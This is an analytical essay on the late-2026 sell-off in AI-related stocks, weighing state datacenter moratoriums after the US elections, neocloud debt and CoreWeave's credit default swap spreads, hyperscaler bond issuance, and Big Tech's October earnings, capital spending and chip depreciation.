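*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the election for SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centers, forecasts that the US will add 62.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2028. The 30% that UBS considers at risk would be about 19 gigawatts. If Texas's share of 2028 projects resembles its 27% share of all planned capacity, a complete stop in Texas would account for nearly all of UBS's figure. So would a partial stop across every state whose new governor promised one, since these states have about 40% of pending US capacity,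 according to Cleanview, a market intelligence company. Both readings take "at risk" to mean exposed to a pause, not permanently lost.

The year a project is due matters because a freeze on approvals can't stop projects that are already approved. Barkin and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 across their top 20 states was under construction, while most of the 2028 capacity hadn't been started. The Japanese bank Nomura also judged 2028 projects more exposed than those for 2027. On these numbers, the election left the next year of construction largely intact, so chipmakers' 2027 sales should have been fairly safe on the day their shares collapsed.

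Data centers were also running late before the election. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could be delayed. A project that can't get a grid connection before 2029 isn't delayed further if its air permit arrives a year late, so some of the capacity that UBS counted as at risk would probably have missed 2028 anyway.

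In August, UBS expected local opposition and state reviews to force the industry to change how it builds data centers, but not to halt construction, according to a summary of its report in Sina Finance's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆* (2026). The bank also expected US investment in AI computing to reach about 3% of GDP by 2027.

### What a delay is worth

A delay costs investors money because they value a dollar of profit less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that comes a year late is worth 1/1.10, or 91 cents, of a dollar that comes on time. If 30% of a year's additions slip by one year, the present value of that year's additions falls by

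0.30 × (1 − 1/1.10) = 2.7%

Less favorable assumptions give larger losses:

| What happens to the year's additions | Loss of present value |
|---|---|
| 30% slip by one year | 2.7% |
| 30% slip by two years | 5.2% |
| 30% slip by four years, a full governor's term | 9.5% |
| All of them slip by one year | 9.1% |
| Companies cancel 30% outright | 30% |

Chip shares fell 12% on November 5. In the table, only outright cancellation gives a larger loss than that, and even this comparison overstates how much of the fall politics could explain. The table covers one year of additions in one country, whereas a share price reflects profits from all future years and from customers worldwide. A company whose shares trade at 25 times its yearly profit gets roughly 4% of its value from any single year. Losing 30% of one year's profit would lower the share price by about 1.2%, and delaying that 30% by a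 year would lower it by about 0.1%.

So investors who sold because of the election must have feared something much bigger than a one-year pause affecting 2028. One possibility is that they expected slower growth for good. A standard formula for a company whose payouts grow at a steady rate is

share price = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, the shares are worth 20 times next year's payout. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.3%, the shares are worth 17.5 times the payout, a fall of 12%. A rise in the discount rate from 10% to 10.7% would have the same effect. The fall in chip shares therefore looks less absurd, since a modest change of opinion about the distant future is enough to produce it.

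There were reasons for such a change of opinion. In *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, Long and Webb (2026) reported in July that supporters of AI feared New York's one-year moratorium would embolden Democrats elsewhere, and in November candidates with similar promises won in state after state. If restrictions spread to wherever developers go next, delays would recur every year instead of only in 2028. But even if 30% of every future year's additions arrived a year late, the total would fall by only 2.7%. For delay alone to reduce it by 12%, every future sale would have to come about 16 months late.

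Investors may also have worried about chip prices. When buyers compete for scarce memory chips, a small drop in orders can end the shortage and lower the price of every chip sold, which costs the makers far more than the missing orders. This would fit the especially large falls in Micron's and Sandisk's shares. Another worry is that delays could bankrupt some smaller customers and end their chip orders. A neocloud that has borrowed for a site must pay interest whether or not the site opens, so it could fail because of a delay that would cost Amazon very little.

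These fears depend on guesses about how far restrictions will spread and how fragile the industry's customers are, and none follows directly from what voters decided on November 3. Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives complained on the Friday that investors had treated the Democratic victory as if it would end the construction boom, and calculations based on the known pauses support him. Explaining the rest of the fall requires either a much gloomier political forecast or causes other than politics, including the forced selling and profit-taking that the share prices suggest.

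### Who could gain from limits on building

Some investors arguably had reason to welcome the restrictions. Gioino reported that analysts and economists had argued that political resistance could partly deflate an AI bubble without bursting it.

Scarcity could help companies that already own data centers. Suppose a pause leaves total capacity 5% smaller than it would have been, and this raises rents by 10%. Owners then earn 10% more from each finished data center, and the industry's total revenue is 4.5% higher (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). But if customers can easily use less computing or go abroad for it, rents will hardly rise and the smaller capacity will reduce revenue.

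Limits could also keep the hyperscalers from overspending. Each company builds partly because its rivals do, and none wants to run short of capacity. A legal limit that binds all of them would let each spend less without falling behind the others.

However, the limits don't affect everyone equally. Virginia had no state election this year, and Pennsylvania is not among the states that Stock and Thornton list, yet the two states together have more proposed capacity than Texas. Companies with money and a choice of sites can move there. Moratoriums in some states might therefore shift construction without reducing it much, and the hyperscalers would also have to pay for new land and longer power lines. That would weaken both the scarcity and the restraint. The argument also doesn't explain why investors sold hyperscaler stocks on Thursday.

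### The responses of Trump, the industry and Congress

Trump refused to change course, writing on the Friday that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his term for AI, and that only foolish leaders would turn down the riches it brings. But he had already softened his approach to local opponents. In August he warned that communities rejecting data centers risked becoming "backwards and poor", but by October he was suggesting that companies pay residents a "dividend" in return for their support.

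The Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobbying group, said after the election that it remained committed to growth and would work with residents to understand their priorities. It did not say in its statement whether any company was delaying or reconsidering projects. Ohio's largest business organization publicized a report that data centers had added more than $9 billion to the state's economy in the previous year, according to Kasler (2026), in *Voters pushed back on data centers*. The report may not persuade many opponents, since they mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and a town can be worse off with a data center even if the state gains.

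On November 23, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was looking to ban US companies from building AI data centers abroad. Such a ban could make the state moratoriums harder on these companies. A company that loses a site in Texas can now replace it with one in Canada or the Gulf, but under the ban it would have to find another American community willing to accept a data center.

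Congress passed a bill that would mostly help the industry. On December 1 the outgoing Republican House voted 249 to 176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up federal approval of power lines and other energy projects. By the next day the bill was awaiting Trump's decision. It should shorten some waits for electricity, but Section 2107 is meant to stop utilities from passing certain grid costs of large data centers on to other customers. Lindsey Walter of the consultancy Evolved Energy Research said that the section "puts most of the cost of data center growth on data centers".

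The bill doesn't change zoning, siting or state permits, so it can't override a moratorium in Texas or a charter amendment in Sunbury. It might shorten some moratoriums. One of Hinojosa's conditions is proof that households won't pay more for electricity, and a federal rule that makes data centers cover their own grid costs would help meet it. The Texas Legislature, which convenes on January 12, would still have to settle her demands on water, union labor and local consent.

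## Debt markets and the mid-October slide

AI shares first fell heavily three weeks before the election, in the week of October 12 to 16, as investors worried about how much AI companies were borrowing. The Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5% that week and the S&P 500 lost 1.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave lost 25.2%. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia index of chip shares fell for eight trading days in a row. That was every trading day since the October 6 record, and the index's longest losing streak since October 2008. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) attributes the neoclouds' particularly heavy losses to their borrowing.

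CoreWeave's bonds fell too. A bond pays fixed interest, so when its price drops, a new buyer earns a higher return, or yield. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites CNBC's figures for a CoreWeave bond that pays 9.75% a year until 2031. It yielded 15.78%, so it was trading at roughly 80 cents on the dollar. CNBC did not name a single trigger. Traders at the investment bank Evercore ISI described the market as "basically saying 'no mas' to AI debt without operating cash flow support".

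Goldman Sachs, by contrast, raised its rating of CoreWeave's shares from neutral to buy on Monday, October 19, arguing that the company has an advantage over other neoclouds while computing capacity is scarce. The shares rose more than 7% during the day but closed 0.4% lower. Two weeks later, Goldman's credit strategists warned that AI companies were flooding the bond market. The two views are compatible because shareholders can profit from growth that lenders would rather not finance.

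### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud usually starts by signing a contract with a customer, often a hyperscaler or an AI lab, to rent out a set amount of computing power for several years. It then borrows most of the price of the chips, using the chips and the customer's payments as security. Lenders care a lot about who the customer is, because Microsoft is more likely than a startup to keep paying.

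In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave arranged a $3.1 billion "delayed draw" loan secured by its equipment. The lenders commit the money in advance, and the company borrows it in stages as it needs it.

The chip loan doesn't cover a neocloud's buildings, power equipment or down payment on the chips, so the company also sells shares or borrows without offering security. CoreWeave raised more than $10 billion that quarter from unsecured debt and convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. Unsecured lenders charge higher interest and tend to get nervous sooner because, if the company goes bankrupt, they have no claim on the chips until the secured lenders have been repaid.

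An imaginary neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with $800 million of borrowed money and $200 million of its owners' money. A customer contracts to pay it $320 million a year for five years. Power, rent and staff cost $80 million a year, which leaves $240 million. Repaying the loan at 9% interest in five equal annual installments takes about $206 million a year, so the owners keep about $34 million. Over five years that comes to about $172 million, less than they put in. They make a profit only if the chips still earn money after the contract ends.

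At 15% interest, roughly what investors were demanding from CoreWeave in October, the installment is $239 million and the owners keep about $1 million a year. Higher rates hurt the company when it borrows for the next batch of chips, or when an old loan falls due before the company has earned enough to repay it. They don't change the cost of an existing fixed-rate loan.

Delays hurt the neocloud even if rates stay the same. The customer doesn't pay until the service is running, but the lender charges interest from the day the neocloud draws the money. If the chips sit idle for six months, the interest is $36 million, more than a year's profit. A customer might also use the delay to renegotiate or leave. If the customer left, the neocloud could rent the chips to someone else, but only at the market price, which was high in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael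 Intrator, said in August that rents for the newest Nvidia chips were setting records and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago.

### CoreWeave's debts

CoreWeave needs new money even to repay its old debt. Its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.7 billion of cash in the first half of the year. In the same six months, it repaid $5.2 billion of debt and spent $14.1 billion on property and equipment. It covered the gap by borrowing $16.7 billion and selling $3.0 billion of shares. Some of the repayments may have been voluntary, since companies often replace loans early to get better terms. But another $7.5 billion was due within a year, and the company had $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash.

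Reports of CoreWeave's total debt range from about $35 billion to more than $51 billion. The company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission lists $35.6 billion of debt on June 30 and $558 million of debt interest for the quarter. The higher figures probably include leases, since the balance sheet shows $35.1 billion of debt and $16.5 billion of lease liabilities, for a total of $51.6 billion. Counting leases makes sense because a neocloud that stops paying rent loses the building its chips are in.

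About 90% of the debt is "recourse" debt, meaning lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself for repayment, not just a subsidiary or the assets behind the loan. One failed project would therefore be a problem for the whole company.

CoreWeave's interest costs have grown about as fast as its revenue. Its interest expense was $311 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, net interest expense was $846 million and revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Interest was about 23% of revenue in both quarters.

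Intrator responded to the October sell-off by saying that CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue its customers have contracted to pay in future, "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog was $104 billion at the end of June. Deutsche Bank estimated that about two thirds of it came from customers with investment-grade (lower-risk) credit ratings, including Microsoft and Meta. In the second quarter, CoreWeave kept 59% of its revenue after running costs, before interest and the cost of its equipment. If that continued, the backlog would yield about $61 billion, comfortably more than the existing debt.

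But EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) notes that part of the backlog depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. That requires buying chips it doesn't yet own, and it plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026 alone. Intrator's claim is plausible for CoreWeave's existing debt, but lenders were worried about the debt it still had to take on.

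They soon forced CoreWeave to change its plans. By November 11, the company had ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being, although it had relied heavily on such debt in the spring (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

### Default odds from credit default swaps

A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt. On November 5 CoreWeave's five-year spread reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or 12.679%, according to The Straits Times. At that spread, insuring $10 million of debt cost about $1.27 million a year. The chipmaker Intel also had a record spread of 149.7 basis points.

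To turn a spread into default odds, suppose that sellers only want to break even. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the yearly rate at which the company defaults if it has survived so far. Let *R* be the recovery rate, the share of their money that lenders get back after a default. The seller then expects to pay out *h* × (1 − *R*) a year for each dollar insured, and the spread must equal that amount. Therefore

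hazard rate = spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

Traders usually assume a recovery of 40%. CoreWeave's hazard rate is then 0.12679 ÷ 0.60 = 0.211, or about 21% a year. The chance of surviving five years at that rate is e^(−5 × 0.211) = 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of default. The same steps give these results for other spreads:

| Company | Date | Spread (basis points) | Hazard rate per year | Implied chance of default within five years |
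|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | October 15 | 1,038 | 17% | 58% |
| CoreWeave | November 5 | 1,267.9 | 21% | 65% |
| Oracle | October 15 | 282 | 4.7% | 21% |
| Intel | November 5 | 149.7 | 2.5% | 12% |

Assuming a lower recovery reduces the implied chance of default. If lenders would get back only 20% rather than 40%, the same CoreWeave spread implies a 55% chance of default instead of 65%, because the seller loses more on each default and fewer defaults are enough to justify the fee. CoreWeave's unsecured lenders might well recover less than 40%, since other lenders have first claim on many of the chips.

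More importantly, sellers of protection want extra pay for a risk that is likely to hit them in a bad year, when other AI borrowers are also failing and money is hard to find. The formula treats this extra pay, called a risk premium, as expected losses, so the odds it gives are too high. In *AI债务风险骤升*, an article about a later CoreWeave record, the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (2026) also noted that implied odds are usually well above the actual default rate. If CoreWeave's true hazard rate were 12% a year, expected losses would justify a spread of only 720 basis points, and the other 548 would be premium. The chance of default within five years would be 45%. Nobody can observe the true rate, so this split is only an illustration.

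The overstatement is easier to see with stronger companies. Oracle had a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade, and historically no more than about 2% of BBB companies have defaulted within five years. Its spread implied a 21% chance of default. Investors may have thought the rating was out of date, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Owen (2026) reports in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* that insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. That would put Nvidia's spread near 160 basis points and its implied default odds above 12%. Few people can have believed that one of the world's most profitable companies had a one-in-eight chance of failing by 2031. More likely, investors with large AI holdings were buying protection on anything related to those holdings.

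A high spread does harm even when it overstates the odds of default, because lenders use it as a guide to what to charge. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned in October that worries about funding could become self-fulfilling. A company that has to keep borrowing can fail because lenders expect it to, even if its customers would have paid on time.

### Bond sales by the biggest companies

The hyperscalers were borrowing on a scale that affected other borrowers' costs, though they were in no danger of default themselves. The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (2026), in *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积*, summarized a report by Goldman credit strategist Amanda Lynam. The report counts Oracle as a fifth hyperscaler, alongside Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In the week before the election results, the five companies completed five bond sales worth $67 billion, bringing their total for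 the year to $296 billion, already more than Goldman had forecast for all of 2026.

Microsoft sold more than $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017. Less than a day earlier, Goldman had forecast that Microsoft wouldn't need to borrow that quarter.

Goldman gave two reasons for the borrowing. The five companies together were spending more on capex than their operations brought in, and some were borrowing early for 2027 because they weren't sure investors would keep lending. Meta said in a regulatory filing that it wanted to secure capital before its competitors used up the available sources. Goldman expected the five companies to issue $440 billion of bonds in 2027, with another $300 billion of loans and bonds for individual projects.

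Bond buyers had begun to demand higher yields because companies were issuing so much AI-related debt. To sell a large new issue, a company usually offers a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds pay. In early November this premium was about 18 basis points for AI-related deals and less than 7 for others. On a $25 billion issue, 18 basis points cost $45 million a year, a small sum for Microsoft. The effect on weaker borrowers could be larger, since a fund that can earn more from Microsoft has less reason to lend to CoreWeave.

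Oracle is between these two groups, as a large, established software company whose rating leaves little room for a downgrade. DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, listed it with CoreWeave among the heavily indebted companies that investors were buying protection against. Reid worried that some funds may hold only investment-grade debt and would have to sell Oracle's bonds if it lost that status. Wallstreetcn reported that, five days after announcing its financing plan, Oracle then used up in one morning a borrowing limit that was supposed to last four years.

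The bond figures leave out much of what these companies owe. Goldman counted $1.7 trillion of lease commitments, more than three quarters of them for leases that hadn't started and so didn't yet appear on balance sheets. It also counted $1.9 trillion of binding commitments to buy things such as servers, electricity and other companies' cloud capacity. Goldman did not expect these commitments to shut the big companies out of the bond market, because most have ratings high enough to fall several steps without losing access. Neoclouds borrow against hyperscalers' promises to rent computing power, so they need the hyperscalers to keep making such commitments.

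### Microsoft's retreat from some neocloud projects

Microsoft had committed more than $80 billion to renting computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, a British neocloud, according to Sina Finance. In October, Microsoft began to pull back. Wheatley (2026) reported on October 18 in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Microsoft had left Nscale's data-center project in the United Kingdom, which threatened Nscale's plan to list its shares.

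More such news arrived on the day of the sell-off. 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026) reported that Microsoft had left three Nscale projects and was watching Nebius, IREN and Nscale more closely because of late deliveries and rising costs. ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Microsoft had also turned down an option to more than double the capacity it rents from Nscale in Texas. The expansion could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars. The decision did not affect Microsoft's existing Texas agreement.

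IREN's data center in Texas was running weeks or months late, and there were concerns about its wiring, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). A Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company adjusts large infrastructure plans as circumstances change. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, had said on the quarterly earnings call that delays at neoclouds had kept Microsoft's AI spending below expectations, and the company cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

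Sina Finance attributed Microsoft's review to the political backlash against data centers. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because Microsoft left the British project more than two weeks before Americans voted, and it complained about late buildings and costs. It seems more likely that Microsoft lost patience with delays, as in the example above. Still, election results that threatened further delays in Texas would have made the same contracts look riskier, so the two pieces of news probably reinforced each other.

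### Debt prices before and after the vote

Lenders were worried about CoreWeave long before the election. Judging by CNBC's October figures, its CDS spread was around 400 basis points a year earlier and around 900 in the week of the stock market record. In mid-October it was between 1,000 and 1,200, and Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quoted Reuters calling the company's bonds distressed. The record spread on November 5 was only about 70 basis points above the October peak that Reuters reported. CoreWeave's bond yields, at just over 16%, were also about the same as three weeks before.

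The debt explanation of the sell-off predicted that the bond market would come under strain first and that the most indebted companies would fall hardest, as happened. It explains well why neocloud shares halved. Rating agencies had also given warnings. Moody's calculated in September that the hyperscalers' financial commitments had grown eightfold since 2023, to $2.8 trillion, and S&P Global said on October 15 that the margin for error in AI financing was narrowing.

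However, the strain was mostly confined to AI borrowers. Goldman's figures imply that on November 4, the day before the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, the average investment-grade company paid about 0.9 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, and the average riskier company about 3.2 points more. Both gaps were near their highest since March but low by the standard of past decades, so corporate bond investors in general were not preparing for a crisis.

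The effect of the vote is much harder to find in these prices. CoreWeave's record came on a day with alarming news about Microsoft's contracts, heavy bond sales and a collapse in AI shares. Falling share prices push spreads up because they make it harder for a company to raise money and leave less equity to absorb losses before its lenders do. So some of the rise in CDS spreads on November 5 was a result of the sell-off and can't be evidence of its cause. A useful test would compare spreads at the close on November 3, 4 and 5 for neoclouds with many unapproved sites in Texas and for equally indebted neoclouds without such sites.

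Even that test would capture only part of the election's effect. Lenders get the same interest whether a company grows quickly or slowly, as long as it survives. A moratorium that stopped a neocloud from expanding but raised the rent on its finished data centers could help its bonds and hurt its shares. Goldman's economists expected any moratoriums to be brief. Lynam nevertheless thought spreads were more likely to widen than narrow until early December, mainly because so many AI bonds were coming to market.

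## Big Tech's October earnings and spending on AI

Until late October, investors' doubts about AI centered on neoclouds and their debts. In the last week of the month, investors also began to doubt companies that can pay for much more of their own construction. Alphabet and Microsoft reported their July to September results after trading closed on October 28. Amazon followed a day later, and Meta had reported the week before. Between the closes of October 28 and October 30, the Nasdaq Composite lost 1,113 points, or 4.2%, about half of its net fall from the October 6 record to election day.

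Early in the week, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, filed papers for its planned share offering. The sharp revenue growth in the filing briefly revived technology shares, according to *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026). The S&P 500 rose three days in a row before Alphabet's results ended the run.

### Alphabet's fall

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29 (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 하락...알파벳 시총 670조원 증발*), the stock's worst drop on record, according to Bloomberg (2026, *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears*). The company lost nearly $500 billion in market value (Miller, 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*).

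Total revenue had little to do with the fall in Alphabet's shares. It rose 25% to $127.58 billion, only 0.3% less than analysts expected, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Earnings missed expectations by more. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, or $2.67 excluding a loss on its investments in other companies, while analysts had expected about $3.01.

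The slowdown in Google Search alarmed investors most. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% the previous quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). At 17% growth, Search would have brought in about $2.8 billion more, or roughly $11 billion over a year. The loss of market value was more than 40 times the annual figure, so investors must have expected the slowdown to continue or get worse.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's quarterly filing, that clicks on ads grew only 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year. The price per click rose 4%, which together with the growth in clicks accounts for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). AI answers could produce this pattern, because someone who gets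 an answer at the top of the page has less reason to click on an ad. Lang and Uberti attribute part of the slowdown to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

A general slump in advertising is a less likely cause, because Meta's advertising revenue rose 26% in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

The worry that AI is taking revenue from Search differs from the worry that spending on AI is wasted. If AI is taking that revenue, it works fairly well, and Alphabet has to spend heavily on it just to replace what Search loses. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating". He also thought Alphabet's cloud growth supported the case that it could start taking the AI lead from Microsoft.

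AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, and the index lost only 0.3%. Other big losers included the business-software company ServiceNow, which fell about 27%, and the chip designer Marvell, which fell 13%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

### Amazon and Intel

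*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on October 29. Its sales grew 12%, slightly less than analysts expected, and its forecast for the holiday quarter was cautious. In its earnings release, Amazon (2026) attributed part of the slow growth to the timing of its Prime Day sale, which took place mostly in the second quarter in 2026 instead of the third. Without that shift, sales would have grown about four percentage points faster. But analysts knew about the shift in advance, so it can't explain why sales fell short of their forecasts.

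Amazon's cash flow was more worrying. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was −$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, compared with +$14.8 billion a year earlier. Cash from operations rose 29% to $168.3 billion, but Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment.

Intel's shares fell 29% the next day, their worst session on record. The company had forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers because the AI boom has made memory chips so expensive. The memory shortage, which had tripled Micron's share price, was driving away Intel's customers. Intel's AI business grew, according to 정, so its results are poor evidence that AI spending is unprofitable. They are better evidence that AI spending raises prices for other buyers of memory.

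The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.9% that Friday, its worst day since June, and ended its worst month in more than a year. AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens and drags Wall Street* (2026) attributed the selling to worries that the frenzy around AI had pushed prices too high.

### What the companies spent

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together reported about $207 billion of capex for the quarter. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and its July forecast comes from *谷歌(GOOGL.US)Q2云营收暴涨82%* (智通财经, 2026). Meta's figures come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The table's figures for Amazon and Microsoft come from their earnings releases, including Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, and from accounts of their earnings calls in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍) and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

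| Company | Capex, July to September | Forecast capex for 2026 | Free cash flow | Cloud growth | First share reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% | −12.6% the next day |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | | 48% | about +3% after hours, slightly down the next day |
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | 39% | −7% after hours |
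| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | no comparable business | more than +5% after hours |

The companies' figures in the table aren't perfectly comparable. Amazon gives free cash flow for a year, while the others give it for a quarter. Microsoft's capex figure is larger than the $39.4 billion in cash it paid out. Its $170 billion figure is probably for the calendar year. If it covered the fiscal year ending in June 2027, Microsoft's spending would have to fall sharply after December, even though the company expects late deliveries to arrive around then.

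Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected capital spending on tech infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Alphabet and Amazon both told investors that their spending would rise significantly in 2027.

### Why investors reacted so differently

Investors accepted Meta's higher capex because its revenue grew 26% and beat forecasts. Its shares rose even though capex was 80% higher than a year earlier, free cash flow had turned negative, and on the same day a judge in New Mexico ordered the company to pay $25 billion in penalties.

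Microsoft beat expectations too. Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%, while analysts had expected 44.8%. Microsoft's cash spending was 14.3% below forecasts because of the delays at neoclouds, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

Alphabet's cloud business grew the fastest, but its shares reacted the worst. Search brings in half of Alphabet's revenue, and that money has been paying for the chips. Investors therefore seem to have tolerated heavy spending while the business funding it grew quickly, and to have lost patience when that growth slowed.

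This fits the explanation that doubts about the return on AI spending drove the sell-off, since such doubts would make shares fall around quarterly results. The explanation works well for late October but less well for November 5, when none of the four companies reported. The shares that fell furthest that day belonged to suppliers such as AMD and Micron, which receive the money the four companies spend. The October results were mostly good news for these suppliers. Meta had raised the bottom of its spending forecast by $5 billion, and Microsoft had trimmed its forecast but expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

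These results could explain the fall in chip shares only if investors doubted the spending plans. They had some reason to, because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had negative free cash flow and depended partly on savings and borrowing. Alphabet's operations produced about $42 billion in cash in the quarter, up from $39 billion in the previous one, but its capital expenditure rose from $45 billion to $51 billion.

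However, the companies can't easily stop spending. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run past 2031. These protect suppliers for a while, but Alphabet would have to keep paying for some time after its managers changed their minds.

### How capex reaches the accounts

When a company buys a chip, its free cash flow immediately falls by the full price. Its profit doesn't fall at first, because the company has only exchanged one asset (cash) for another (the chip). It then deducts the price from profit in yearly charges, called depreciation, over the time it expects to use the chip.

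If a company buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, depreciation reduces its profit by $20 billion a year. If it expects them to last three years, the charge is $33 billion a year. Suppose that the chips in fact last five years and bring in $30 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. The accounts would then look like this, before tax and in billions of dollars:

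| Year | Free cash flow | Profit, five-year depreciation | Profit, three-year depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70 | 10 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | −3.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The company makes $50 billion in total whichever accounting method it uses. But depending on the method, it could correctly report a profit of $10 billion, a small loss, or an outflow of $70 billion in the first year.

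Amazon could report its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same release as free cash flow of −$42.4 billion because most of the cost of its new equipment hasn't been deducted from its profit yet.

Depreciation will keep rising even if spending stops growing. A company that buys $100 billion of five-year chips every year records $20 billion of depreciation in the first year, $40 billion in the second and $100 billion from the fifth year on. Revenue has to grow quickly over those years to keep profit steady. The hyperscalers are early in this process and their purchases are still increasing, so their current profits don't yet reflect the full cost of AI.

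Net income is harder still to interpret, because the big companies own stakes in AI companies whose value changes sharply. Microsoft's net income rose 32%, but Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) shows that the increase was 18% without its investments in OpenAI. Amazon's net income fell 2.4% although its operating income rose by more than 60%, because a year earlier it had recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Alphabet's investments gained almost $100 billion in the second quarter and lost $8.7 billion in the third. Investors were watching free cash flow so closely partly because it leaves out these paper gains and losses.

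### How long the chips last

Nobody knows yet how long today's AI chips will stay useful, so companies have to estimate it. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming chip lives that were too long. The companies also disagree with each other. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

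The main argument that AI chips have a short useful life is that they quickly become obsolete. Nvidia releases a better chip roughly every year, and each generation does more computing with the same electricity. A data center with a fixed power supply can therefore earn more by replacing an old chip that still works.

Those who defend longer useful lives for chips argue that old ones can move to easier work. A chip that is too slow to train the newest model can still run a smaller one that answers simple questions. CoreWeave's chief executive reported high rents for older chips, which supports this argument, although he had an interest in saying so. More importantly, those rents came from a shortage. With more than a trillion dollars of new equipment planned for 2027, high rents for old chips in 2026 are weak evidence of what they will earn in 2029.

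Limits on new data centers could shorten or lengthen the time chips stay in use. If builders can't get enough sites but can get plenty of chips, they will replace old chips sooner to make the most of each building, but if chips are scarce as well, they will keep the old ones running.

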